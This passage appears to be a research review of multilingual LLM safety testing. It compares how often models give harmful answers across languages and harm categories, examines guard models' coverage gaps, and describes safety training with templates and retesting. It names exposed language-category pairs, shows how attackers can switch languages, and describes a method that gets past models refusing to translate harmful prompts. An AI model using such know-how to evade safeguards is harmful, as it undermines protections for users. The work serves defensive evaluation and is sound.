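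Research on how models work internally partly supports this. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 kinds of refusal in three small open models, including refusals of hateful requests, refusals to assist crime and replies to incomplete questions. Each kind had its own pattern of internal activity, but strengthening any of the patterns had nearly the same effect of making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of pattern mostly changed how the model refused and had little influence on whether it did. Suppressing the pattern for safety refusals removed most refusals of harmful requests of every type, but many refusals of incomplete or impossible requests remained.

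Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found that eight English-language safety benchmarks had less in common. One factor explained 47% of the variation between 134 models and fitted poorly, while three factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both measure refusal of harmful requests, were closely correlated, at 0.89. But AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, which are also meant to measure this, each belonged to a different factor.

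The scoring may have created some of this separation. All four benchmarks in the refusal factor use a language model as the judge. The two in the contextual harm factor search the answer for set phrases, and the two in the truthfulness factor use other automatic scorers. Because the factors match the scoring methods closely, the study is weak evidence against a shared ability to refuse. Still, it shows that the MultiJail result, which comes from one judge and one set of prompts, may not extend to every safety test.

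A shared ability limits how much the harm category adds to a comparison of models, because a model that is safer than another on fraud is probably safer on weapons too. Categories can still differ in exposure. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the share of safe answers ranged from 86.5% for child abuse to 97.8% for requests for personal information. If a category is hard for every model, its prompts have a high *β*, and if it is especially hard for every model in Swahili, they have a high *τ*. Both can happen even when models differ in only one ability.

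### From gaps to a ranking of pairs

Zhang and colleagues split the data in half and estimated the gaps in each half. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.904. Because both halves contained the same prompts, this shows that a particular weapons prompt will have a similar gap if tested again, but not that a new set of weapons prompts would have a similar average gap.

The choice of reference language also affects the list. When the team measured the gaps against another language instead of English, about 55 of the 100 largest gaps stayed in the top 100 on average. That is far more than chance would produce, and some turnover is unavoidable because the reference defines what a gap is. Still, a tester who describes a pair as exposed should specify that this is compared with English.

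Category and language are also poor predictors of a prompt's gap. In a regression, the two together explained 8.2% of the variation, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to individual prompts. If the regression only added the two effects, some of the rest could come from particular language-category pairs. Even so, prompts within the same pair must differ widely.

The team tested the equation's predictions in three ways. The table shows each method's AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a random unsafe answer than to a random safe one. Guessing would score 0.5. The simple table method uses the average rate for each prompt in each language.

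| Data held out | Item response model | The same model without gaps | Simple prompt-by-language table |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the answers | **0.939** | 0.887 | 0.894 |
| One language | **0.875** | **0.875** | 0.500 |
| One family of models | 0.834 | 0.807 | **0.863** |

The gaps improve predictions for a new family of models, so different developers' models must share some of them. But the simple table of past success rates improves predictions more, so a tester who wants to know which prompts will work on a new company's model can use it instead of the equation.

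The strong result for a new language comes from the robustness of the models and the hardness of the prompts. The gaps do not contribute, since a prompt's gap in a language can be measured only by testing it there. The simple table scores 0.5 because it has no entries for the new language. Each prompt's average rate in the other languages would have been a fairer baseline, but the team did not include it among the seven methods they compared.

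The main limitation for a developer is that *τ* describes a prompt in a language across all the models. The equation has no term for a weakness that only one model has in one pair. If a company's newest model failed on weapons in Swahili and no other model did, the gap would reflect little of that failure. The study also leaves out small open models, which fail to understand low-resource languages much more often.

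### Estimating the pair effect directly

Zhang and colleagues estimated a gap for each prompt and grouped the gaps by category afterwards. A tester with one model and a grid of matched prompts can put the pair effect into the equation from the start:

log-odds of a harmful answer = category + language + pair effect + prompt + prompt-by-language gap

The last two terms allow for prompts that are unusually effective in every language or in only one. Leaving out the final term would make the pair effects look more certain than they are. If the gaps within a pair have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the average gap across 17 prompts has a 95% margin of error of about 0.5, enough to raise or lower the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of 1.6. Only new prompts would reduce this margin.

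Ford and colleagues fitted a similar equation with three broad categories: illegal activities, disinformation and unethical behaviour. They found no clear difference between the categories in English or Spanish. The odds of success were 7% lower for unethical behaviour than for illegal activities in English, and 31% higher in Spanish. This implies a pair effect that multiplies the odds by about 1.4, but the intervals for the 7% and 31% differences both easily include no difference.

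Those intervals are wide mainly because each category contains different prompts. An interval for the change between English and Spanish would be narrower, because each prompt appears in both languages. The tester should also repeat the calculation with each prompt left out in turn. If the pair effect disappears without one prompt, as the lead for theft did, a native speaker should check that prompt's translation before the tester attributes the effect to the model.

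## Which pairs have proved most exposed

No single pair has been consistently worst across studies. The closest thing to a repeated result comes from a test of five European languages, in which models from four developers, surprisingly, did worst on propaganda in English. In other tests, the worst results were for weapons, harassment or jailbreaking, in languages from Japanese to Gujarati. Several of these results may have causes other than weak safeguards.

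Few researchers publish results for each pair of language and harm category. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies and sorts them by how finely they report results. Its list of reporting levels includes results by language and results by harm category, but not results by both together.

### Tax crime in Italian and propaganda in English

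M-ALERT, the benchmark from *LLMs Lost in Translation*, is one of the largest language-by-category grids with published results. It combines English, French, German, Italian and Spanish with 32 harm categories, for 160 pairs. Each language has about 15,000 prompts, so a pair has about 470 on average, though the smallest categories have only about 100. The researchers translated the English prompts with three machine translation systems, kept the best version, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. The paper first appeared in December 2024, and eight of the ten models in its main results came out before 2025, so the results are now dated.

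Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 32% of the prompts about tax crime in Italian, compared with 7% in German, 3% in Spanish, 1% in French and none in English. The percentages imply about 328 prompts per language, so chance can't explain the gap. These figures come from the paper's main results, but its abstract attributes the failure in Italian to a newer model, Llama 3.2.

Tax crime in Italian was a weak point for several small models, and it would not have shown up in a grid that tested only larger ones. The smallest Llama 3.2 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the Italian tax prompts and at most 6% of those in any other language. Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, and Qwen 2.5 3B, from Alibaba, were also least safe on tax crime in Italian, at about 15% each. The rate was about 1% or less for Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o and Gemma 2.

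Propaganda was a more widespread problem. A propaganda pair was the worst of the 160 for eight of the ten main models, though the language varied. It was English for four models, German for three and Italian for one. English was also the worst on average:

| Language | Unsafe answers to propaganda prompts, average of ten models |
|---|---|
| English | 39% |
| German | 31% |
| French | 24% |
| Italian | 23% |
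| Spanish | 21% |

Llama 3.1 8B showed the largest gap, giving unsafe answers to 45% of the propaganda prompts in English and between 2% and 7% in the other languages. The researchers had expected models to be safest in English. They checked examples by hand and concluded that neither the translations nor the judge had caused the difference.

What counts as propaganda is less clear. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a fake news article about Donald Trump. Llama 3.1 refused in German, but in English it wrote a piece in which Trump claims to be a great connoisseur of burgers. Many people would call that satire. The model still treated the two languages differently, but a 45% rate doesn't mean that nearly half the answers would help a propagandist.

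The judge, Llama Guard, is another source of doubt. Its verdicts matched people's fairly well overall, but it sometimes missed unsafe answers. The human check used a random sample of 100 prompts, which would contain about seven on propaganda and two on tax crime, too few to show whether the judge was equally accurate on the worst pairs.

### Adversarial prompts in South Asian languages

M-ALERT has no low-resource language. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested English and five South Asian languages on the CompositeHarm benchmark. For each language, it has 140 prompts that use adversarial wording, such as role-play or indirect requests, and 140 that describe harmful situations more plainly. The team machine-translated the prompts, and students fluent in each language corrected the translations. Three open models answered each prompt once, and Llama 3.3 70B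 judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

Averaged over the three models, harmful answers were more than four times as common in Gujarati and Kannada as in English. Much of this comes from Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, which gave harmful answers more than 45% of the time in each of the two languages. This implies that the other two models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 32B, averaged only about 10%.

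Shukla and colleagues conclude that adversarial wording remains a serious threat in other languages, while the plainer "contextual" harms carry over more moderately. The evidence on contextual harms is weak. They report that the contextual prompts contributed little to the refusal and success rates because they mostly led to hallucinated or off-topic answers, so the low rate for these harms may show that the models misunderstood the prompts. The prompts also come from a benchmark for models that read images, and some may make less sense as text alone.

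The paper attributes the pattern to distance from English, but its figures don't fit that explanation well. Gujarati belongs to the same branch of Indo-European as Hindi and Marathi, but its rate is close to that of Kannada, which belongs to a different family. The paper also describes unclassified answers as much rarer in English, but its table gives 56% for English, the same as for Gujarati.

### The findings side by side

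The table covers studies that report on harm categories in more than one language. "History" marks results that come wholly or mostly from models released before 2025.

| Study | Most exposed pairs | Size of the gap | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yong, Menghini and Bach (history) | Terrorism, financial manipulation and misinformation in low-resource languages | All topics: 79% in at least one of four languages, under 1% in English | About 32 prompts per topic |
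| Deng and colleagues (history) | Weapons in Bengali, substance abuse in Thai | All categories on ChatGPT: 28% in Bengali, under 1% in English | About 17 prompts per pair |
| *LLMs Lost in Translation* (history) | Propaganda in English, tax crime in Italian | Llama 3.1: 45%, against 2% to 7% in other languages. Llama 3: 32%, against 0% to 7% | Broad definition of propaganda, little human checking by pair |
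| Joint test by government institutes (history) | Jailbreaking in Japanese | 64%, against 26% in English, on one model | The category is a method of attack |
| Shukla and colleagues (partly history) | Adversarial prompts in Gujarati and Kannada | All prompts: 22% and 21%, against 5% in English | One older model drives much of the result |
| Nawal and colleagues | Harassment in four lower-resource languages | 51 points above English | Counts web pages fetched, not harmful answers |
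| Zhang and colleagues | Theft and weapons in several languages | Average gaps of 4.0 and 2.7 among the 100 largest | One car-theft prompt puts theft first |
| Neuwinger and colleagues | "Harm and misuse" in translated requests | 17% on two models, 0.5% on two others | Average over many languages |
| Ford and colleagues | None clearly worse | Differences between categories too small to confirm | Only three broad categories |

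The studies measured the sizes in the third column in different ways. Ford and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a person rated the answer even mildly harmful, while Shukla and colleagues used yes-or-no judgments from Llama 3.3 70B. Zhang and colleagues measured the extra difficulty of a prompt. A 45% rate in one row and a 22% rate in another therefore don't show which pair is more exposed.

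### Do low-resource languages come out worst?

Models are often less safe, on average, in languages with less available text. Besides the results for Gujarati and Kannada, Migone found higher odds of unsafe answers in the language families that include Swahili and Yoruba. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes IndicJR, a test of 12 South Asian languages in which safety fell consistently as the amount of available text fell. The review also cites a study in which GPT-OSS 20B, in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. That is evidence of a real failure, but a few examples can't show how often it happens.

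In the single-prompt test by Marx and Dunaiski, English was the safest language on every model, but the effect of language was not statistically significant for any individual model. The highest rate of harmful answers, for DeepSeek in Zulu, represents only about eight answers. Across all the models, language affected whether an answer was harmful, harmless or unrelated to the prompt. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that language influences how often a model gives irrelevant answers but doesn't determine whether an answer is harmful. With fewer than 50 prompts per language, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect on harm.

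Languages with fewer resources are not always more exposed. English was the least safe language for about a third of the model configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested, and Japanese, a high-resource language, had some of the weakest results in the joint test. In CompositeHarm, models gave harmful answers about half as often in Assamese as in Gujarati or Kannada, which have more text on the web. This doesn't prove that models are safer in Assamese, because they refused fewer than a third of the requests, and most of their other answers were not harmful. Poor comprehension may be the cause, as in the tests by Malik and colleagues.

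Some models are unsafe in a smaller language because they have had little safety training in any language. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes open models for 35 European languages, with a focus on Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. The developers had trained the chat versions to follow instructions but had not yet aligned them with human preferences. If such a model answers a harmful request in Catalan, that doesn't show that safety training in English fails to carry over to Catalan.

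The studies therefore support the claim that models tend to be more exposed to plainly translated requests in low-resource languages, especially models that understand those languages but have had little safety training in them. This is a weaker claim than the one usually made. It is still unknown whether the worst individual pairs are also in low-resource languages. M-ALERT, the grid with the most prompts per pair, includes no such languages, and most tests that do include them have few prompts per pair or report only averages.

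### Do the same harm categories lead in every language?

Within a single benchmark, categories can rank in a fairly stable order across languages. In M-ALERT, models were generally safe on hate in all five languages and weak on propaganda and cannabis. In the institutes' joint test, protection was weakest against jailbreaking in every language that had jailbreaking prompts. Each test used translations of a single set of prompts, so an unusually difficult category would remain difficult in every language.

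The order of the categories is much less stable when the prompts change. Neuwinger and colleagues tested the same models on two sets of translated prompts, using the same category labels for both. On HarmBench, an English collection of harmful requests, "harm and misuse" had the highest success rate for every model. On WildGuard, another collection, crimes had the highest rate. The two collections contained different kinds of request, so a tester who had used only one could have mistaken its content for a general weakness in the models.

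The way a study measures exposure can also decide which category comes first. Nawal and colleagues recorded how often ten models agreed to fetch a web page for a harmful request, before the models wrote an answer. Switching from English to four lower-resource languages raised this rate by 51 percentage points for harassment but only 10 for copyright, the smallest increase of any category. Copyright had little room to rise because the models already agreed to 88% of those requests in English, and in the lower-resource languages they agreed to about 98%.

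These figures are also better evidence that models fail to recognise harmful requests than that harm follows. In one comparison, models fetched a page for 62% of harmful requests and 97% of harmless ones in English. In Igbo, they did so for 92% and 94%, barely distinguishing between the two. After reading the page, a model can still refuse or write an answer that nobody could use.

Ford and colleagues at the data company Appen collected 52,272 human ratings and found no clear difference between their three harm categories in either language. This doesn't contradict the M-ALERT result on propaganda, because their disinformation category is broader and had only 68 prompts, compared with more than 1,000 for propaganda in M-ALERT.

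It is hard to identify the most exposed pairs by combining studies, because the studies categorize harms differently. The benchmarks that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed have between one and 44 categories, with inconsistent names and definitions. Their review proposes a shared list and maps the existing categories onto it, which would help researchers compare results for the same type of harm. The requests would still differ in how blatant they are, and only 30% of the datasets state that they include adversarial prompts.

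### Do the worst pairs recur across models?

Propaganda in English is the best example of a pair that recurs across models. It was the worst of M-ALERT's 160 pairs for Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral Small and Gemma 2, and among the additional models for Llama 3.3 70B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5. These models come from Meta, Mistral, Google and Alibaba, so one company's training methods can't explain the pattern. However, M-ALERT used the same prompts and judge for every model, so a peculiarity of either would also recur.

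Other evidence suggests that the most exposed pair varies by model. It was propaganda in German for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, and kidnapping in Italian for Alibaba's QwQ 32B. Gemma 2 gave no unsafe answers about kidnapping in Italian.

Ford and colleagues tested four models between October 2025 and January 2026 without telling the raters which model had written each answer. The ranking of the models changed with the language, so the models were not all weak in the same languages to the same degree.

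Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were much safer than Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni in both English and Spanish, but the most vulnerable model was Pixtral in English and Qwen Omni in Spanish. GPT-5 had about twice Claude's odds of giving a harmful answer in English, but the two were indistinguishable in Spanish.

The type of attack also mattered. In Spanish, role-play lost more of its effectiveness than adding noise or distractions did, while harmful images became relatively more effective. Ford and colleagues argue that safety training responds to English persuasion techniques and that images depend less on language. Their results fit that explanation but don't establish it, since the team had no access to the models' training. Translation may also have weakened the persuasive wording.

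*A Multilingual Red Teaming–Driven Safety Analysis of LLMs* (Pandeiro, Cabarrão and Moniz, 2026) reports a smaller change in ranking. Of five models tested in English and Portuguese, Sugarloaf 3.1 was the safest overall, but Vesuvius 4.0 was slightly safer in Portuguese. Both were safer than GPT-4o. The slight lead in Portuguese could be due to chance, so this is weaker evidence than the reversal in Spanish. Neither study identifies a harm category behind the change.

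Weak pairs can also disappear between versions of a model. The rate of unsafe answers about tax crime in Italian fell from 32% for Llama 3 8B to 0.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released three months later. The rate for propaganda in English barely improved over a longer period. It was 54% for Llama 3 8B in April 2024, 45% for Llama 3.1 8B in July and 49% for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B in December.

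## Using the results to decide where safety work goes

Once a confirmation run has shown which pairs are really weak, the developer has to decide which to repair first. The choice depends on whether the aim is to protect ordinary users, who mostly write in their own language, or to stop attackers, who can pick any language.

### Protecting users and stopping attackers

For ordinary users, a reasonable estimate of the harm from a pair is:

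expected harm = risky requests per month × rate of harmful answers × severity

To protect against attackers, safety work should lower the highest rate in any language within each harm category. Each category needs its own figure because advice on fraud doesn't help someone who wants to build a weapon.

In this invented example, a model gives harmful answers to 40% of requests about illegal drugs in Swahili, 38% in Bengali and 12% in Hindi. Users send 1,000 such requests a month in Swahili, 4,000 in Bengali and 30,000 in Hindi. Repairing any of these pairs lowers its rate of harmful answers to 5%.

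| Pairs repaired | Attacker's best option | Harmful answers per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 5,520 |
| Swahili | 38% | 5,170 |
| Hindi | 40% | 3,420 |
| Swahili and Bengali | 12% | 3,850 |
| All three | 5% | 1,750 |

Repairing only the Swahili pair, which ranks highest, does little for either aim. The attacker switches to Bengali and succeeds 38% of the time, and the monthly total falls by 6%. Repairing Hindi cuts the total by 38% but makes no difference to the attacker. The developer has to repair both Swahili and Bengali to make the attacker's job much harder.

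The second column assumes that the attacker uses one language. If success in each language were independent, an attacker who tries each request in all three would succeed 67% of the time before any repair and 48% after the Swahili repair. If the same requests tended to succeed in every language, the drop would be closer to the two percentage points in the table.

With 200 prompts per pair, a tester couldn't reliably tell a 40% failure rate from a 38% one. A developer worried about attackers should therefore set a maximum acceptable failure rate for each harm category and reduce the rate in every language that exceeds it.

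The user formula has weaknesses too. Current usage understates the need in languages that people avoid because the model handles them badly. Severity is also hard to set. For weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum recommends measuring uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a user could already do with other resources. An answer that repeats an easily found web page provides little uplift. The same answer can also be more dangerous in one country than in another, for example where controls on biological materials are weak.

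### Finding the part that failed

A chatbot product usually combines a language model with one or more guard models, separate models that screen prompts or answers for harm. When a product gives harmful answers in Thai, the language model may have failed to refuse, the guard may have failed to detect the harm, or both may have failed. The Forum says it is still unclear which of these explains the weaker protection outside English.

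The developer can send the same prompts to the model alone and to the finished product, and compare the rates of harmful answers.

| Pair | Model alone | Finished product | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, Thai | 30% | 28% | The model complies and the guard misses most of it |
| Weapons, Swahili | 31% | 3% | The model complies but the guard catches it |
| Self-harm, Korean | 3% | 15% | Something the product adds, such as web pages |

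Testing only the product, with its guard in place, would make the Swahili and weapons pair look safe. Such a test may be enough for a chatbot, but the developer may also sell access to the model without the guard, or release the model for anyone to download.

Before repairing either part, the developer should have a native speaker read the prompts that succeeded. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found severe mistranslations among the prompts with the largest gaps between languages, including a request about stealing a car that became, in Bengali, a request about warming one up. The developer should correct faulty prompts and run the test again, because training a model to refuse a prompt like this one would teach it to refuse harmless requests.

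If the prompts are sound and the model understands them but still complies, the natural remedy is to add safety training data in that language. Some models in the same study were weakest in English, and more Swahili data would not address their main problem.

If the guard flags a request in English but misses its translation, the developer can switch to a guard with wider coverage, or translate each message into English before screening it. Translation lets the developer keep a guard that works well in English, but it delays every message, and the guard can miss a harmful request if the translator turns "drugs" into "medicine". Romanised and mixed-language text is likely to cause more of these errors. The developer could screen both the original and the translation and block the message if the guard flags either, though this would also block more harmless messages.

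### What guard-model coverage means in practice

Guard models now nominally cover many languages. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) cite reported coverage of 17 languages for PolyGuard and 119 for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, but note that much of the multilingual data used to build such models is machine-translated English.

They also tested PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard in 11 languages. Each guard had to distinguish hateful statements without slurs or open insults from harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as a sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it. Each language had about 140 hateful statements and at least 418 harmless sentences. The table shows five of the languages.

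| Language | Hate missed, Qwen3Guard 8B | Hate missed, PolyGuard | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9% | 1% | 26% | 61% |
| Italian | 11% | 1% | 26% | 59% |
| Polish | 19% | 3% | 31% | 64% |
| Arabic | 63% | 16% | 29% | 69% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77% | 40% | 20% | 57% |

PolyGuard caught most of the hateful Arabic sentences, but largely because it flagged most Arabic sentences, including more than two-thirds of the harmless ones (last column). AUC is a fairer measure, on which guessing scores 0.5. PolyGuard scored 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in romanised Hindi, although both languages were in its training data. On a comparable measure, individual native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanised Hindi.

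A larger guard barely helped in Arabic and romanised Hindi. Between the smallest Qwen3Guard and the 8B version, the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in romanised Hindi, while the average for the other nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81. A developer who upgraded the guard and checked only the average would see a clear improvement and miss the weak results in these two languages.

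These guards are designed to judge requests to a chatbot, which is a different task from detecting hate speech, so the percentages don't show how many requests about fraud or weapons they would miss. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, which builds safety systems. But the results do show that a guard may not work well in a language on its coverage list. Before relying on a guard in a weak pair, a developer should test it on harmful requests in that pair and on harmless ones that resemble them.

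### Extending safety training with templates

Safety training in many languages needs a large supply of harmful prompts with suitable answers. Translating English ones is harder than it sounds, because a well-aligned model will often refuse to translate a harmful prompt. In October 2026, Neuwinger and colleagues published a method that gets round this:

1. A language model finds the few words that make an English prompt harmful and replaces them with labelled blanks, such as "illicit substance".
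2. It translates the remaining text, which is now harmless, and writes two paraphrases of it.
3. It fills the blanks with harmful terms in the new language, up to five times for each version.
4. It also fills them with harmless terms, which produces similar requests that a model ought to answer.
5. Where they fit, it inserts local groups, organisations or events from a list made for each language.

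The team turned 2,500 English prompts into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, using a second model to check the output. In a small check covering 11 languages, native or fluent speakers agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so some of the refusals the study counts as needless may have been reasonable.

The team used part of this data to train four small open models in two stages. The first stage used examples of refusals and helpful answers, mixed with a larger amount of ordinary instruction data. The second used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. The table gives results before training and after each stage. The first two columns of results are averages over up to 60 languages, using HarmBench prompts that the team had kept out of training.

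| Model | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 63 → 50 → 51 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% | 80 → 73 → 72 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 83 → 76 → 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 84 → 68 → 69 |

The three models with the most room to improve ended with far fewer harmful answers. Apertus 1.5 was already fairly safe and improved mainly by refusing fewer harmless requests. Two other judge models checked a sample of answers from Apertus 8B and Llama. Their labels agreed only moderately with the original judge's, but also showed a large fall in harmful answers.

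The effect on needless refusals varied by model. Olmo refused about 3% of harmless requests before training and 20% afterwards. Its rate in English stayed at about 10%, so a developer who checked only English would have missed the increase. Llama's rate changed little on this test, but its refusals rose from 5% to 25% on OR-Bench, a separate English test. The team's judge rated about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful, so the ideal refusal rate there is above zero.

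For Apertus 8B and Llama, most of the increase in refusals after the first stage disappears if only full refusals count, because many of the extra refusals were partial or hedged answers. The loss in mathematics is clearer, at between 7 and 16 points for all four models. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest it may come from the quality of the ordinary instruction data.

Training also reduced the success rate of harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak prompts, from 32% to 0.2% for Apertus 8B and from 25% to 0.5% for Llama. The training data also included wrapped prompts, so these results are weaker evidence of protection against a new kind of jailbreak.

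Neuwinger and colleagues break results down by harm category only for models without this training. On HarmBench, those models were weakest on misuse of code, misinformation, digital crimes, and chemical and biological misuse. On prompts from WildGuard, the collection that supplied the training data, they were weakest on digital crimes, followed by sex-related crimes and controlled items. Apertus 70B, for example, gave harmful answers to 31% of the WildGuard prompts about digital crimes. Digital crime is the best candidate for a general weak spot because it ranks high on both sets. But it is unknown whether training reduced harmful answers about digital crimes as much as those about harassment, where the models were already fairly safe. A developer would need that result for each pair of language and harm category before calling the repair complete.

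### Whether a repair spreads to other languages

The training data covered 44 languages, and the team tested 16 more that it had left out. The rates of harmful answers before and after both stages were:

| Model | 43 trained languages, without English | 16 languages left out |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

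The untrained languages improved nearly as much as the trained ones. Some, such as Bosnian, which is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, had close relatives in the training data. But a close relative wasn't necessary. Basque isn't related to any other living language, and its rate fell from 29% to 1.5% on Llama and from 14% to 1.7% on Apertus.

The averages hide some failures. On Apertus, the rate fell only from 12% to 10% in Zulu and from 11% to 7% in Hausa, two of the languages left out of the training data. On Olmo, the rate in Amharic rose from 6% to 23%, even though Amharic was in the training data. Olmo's Amharic may have been too poor before the training to produce many harmful answers, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

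These results show that training in 44 languages helps in others. The team didn't train on one language at a time, so the results don't show whether training in Swahili alone would help in Zulu. Training in English alone doesn't seem to be enough. Neuwinger and colleagues cite a separate project, RefusEU, which found that English-only refusal training carried over unevenly to other languages.

Approaches other than templates can also work. A public version of Llama 3.1 8B from the RefusEU project gave harmful answers to 0.0% of the non-English MultiJail prompts, compared with 0.9% for the template-trained version and 3.3% for the original. These rates don't measure how often each version refuses harmless requests.

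Another reason to train broadly is that refusal may be largely one shared ability, as the item response study suggests, in which case strengthening it should help with several kinds of harm at once. Broad training also leaves an attacker fewer weak languages to switch to.

Targeted safety training uses less data and might cause fewer needless refusals elsewhere. The prompts with the largest gaps in the item response study are natural targets, but the study did not test training on them. A model could learn to refuse those exact requests without becoming safer on similar ones, and the mistranslated prompts would have to be removed before training.

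Broad training therefore looks like the better starting point when many languages are weak, followed by targeted work on whatever remains weak. For Apertus, the targeted work would cover Zulu and Hausa. If the model already gives detailed, dangerous answers for one pair, the developer shouldn't wait for the next round of training and can tighten the guard for that pair now.

### Retesting after a repair

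A retest, like a confirmation run, needs new prompts, and after a repair these must be prompts the model hasn't seen in any language. Neuwinger and colleagues split their WildGuard data by original English prompt, with 2,000 for training and 500 for testing, and kept every translation and variant of a prompt in the same set. Otherwise the model could have trained on a request in Thai and then been tested on the same request in Korean.

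If the English version of a benchmark has leaked into a model's training data, its translations are no longer fully unseen. The Forum warns that such leaks are harder to detect in multilingual data, and it recommends protecting test sets and regularly replacing old prompts.

The retest should also vary the details of each request. When Neuwinger and colleagues filled each HarmBench template with one set of details, 12% of the templates drew a harmful answer from Apertus 70B. When they used all their sets, up to five per template, 30% did. Part of that increase comes from making more attempts, so the developer should make the same number before and after the repair.

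Testing only the repaired pair would miss side effects such as Olmo's in Amharic. The developer also needs to rerun a sample from the rest of the grid and include harmless requests in every language. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, finding one language with an error rate 10 percentage points above a 10% baseline took about 200 cases per language, and finding one 5 points above it took about 800.

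### What to publish and what to withhold

The Forum wants developers to break results down by language, dialect or script, harm category, attack method and level of disagreement between raters, instead of reporting a single score. Sabadin and colleagues also propose publishing the gap between the best- and worst-served languages, alongside the gap that chance alone would produce.

Detailed results can help attackers choose where to start, for example by showing that a model is weakest on weapons in one language. For weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks, the Forum recommends keeping the test prompts private and publishing the methods and aggregate results. Following this advice makes it hard to report every pair. One compromise is to give the full grid to government safety institutes and publish the rates for the most dangerous categories only after the weaknesses are fixed.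 There is less reason to delay publishing the rates for harms such as insults or misinformation.

Sensitive information can also leak before publication. Multilingual tests pass through translators, translation software and annotation platforms, and the Forum warns that some of these may not have been vetted to handle dangerous material. Export-control laws may restrict who can see the prompts, which makes it harder to hire reviewers abroad.

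Neuwinger and colleagues released their whole dataset, including harmful prompts and jailbreak wrappers, to anyone who accepts a content warning. This gives developers working on smaller languages training data they could hardly afford to make themselves. But attackers can download it too, and once developers train on it, the public test prompts will be less useful for measuring progress.

### The New Delhi commitments

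Companies have made few public promises about any of this. The main one is the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and several Indian companies signed at a summit in India in February 2026. Under the text quoted in The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026), the signatories will evaluate multilingual capabilities on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts", but can choose the tools, benchmarks and AI systems themselves. They also agreed to work with local organisations on tests for under-represented languages. India's IT ministry, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, says this will include building "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise".

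Tech Policy Press' *A multilingual paradigm for AI created by all for all* calls the pledge a massive step forward but notes that it is nonbinding. It is also loosely worded. Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* reports that the subset will consist of under-represented languages, but the wording in The Indian Express doesn't require that, so a company could apparently keep the pledge by testing French and German. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the agreement as a pair of safety commitments, but the quoted passages concern how well models perform in different languages and don't mention harmful requests.

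The signatories promised to publish anonymised AI usage statistics, but not test results, by the next summit, in Switzerland. If companies broke the statistics down by language, outside researchers could use them to estimate how many people each weak pair affects.
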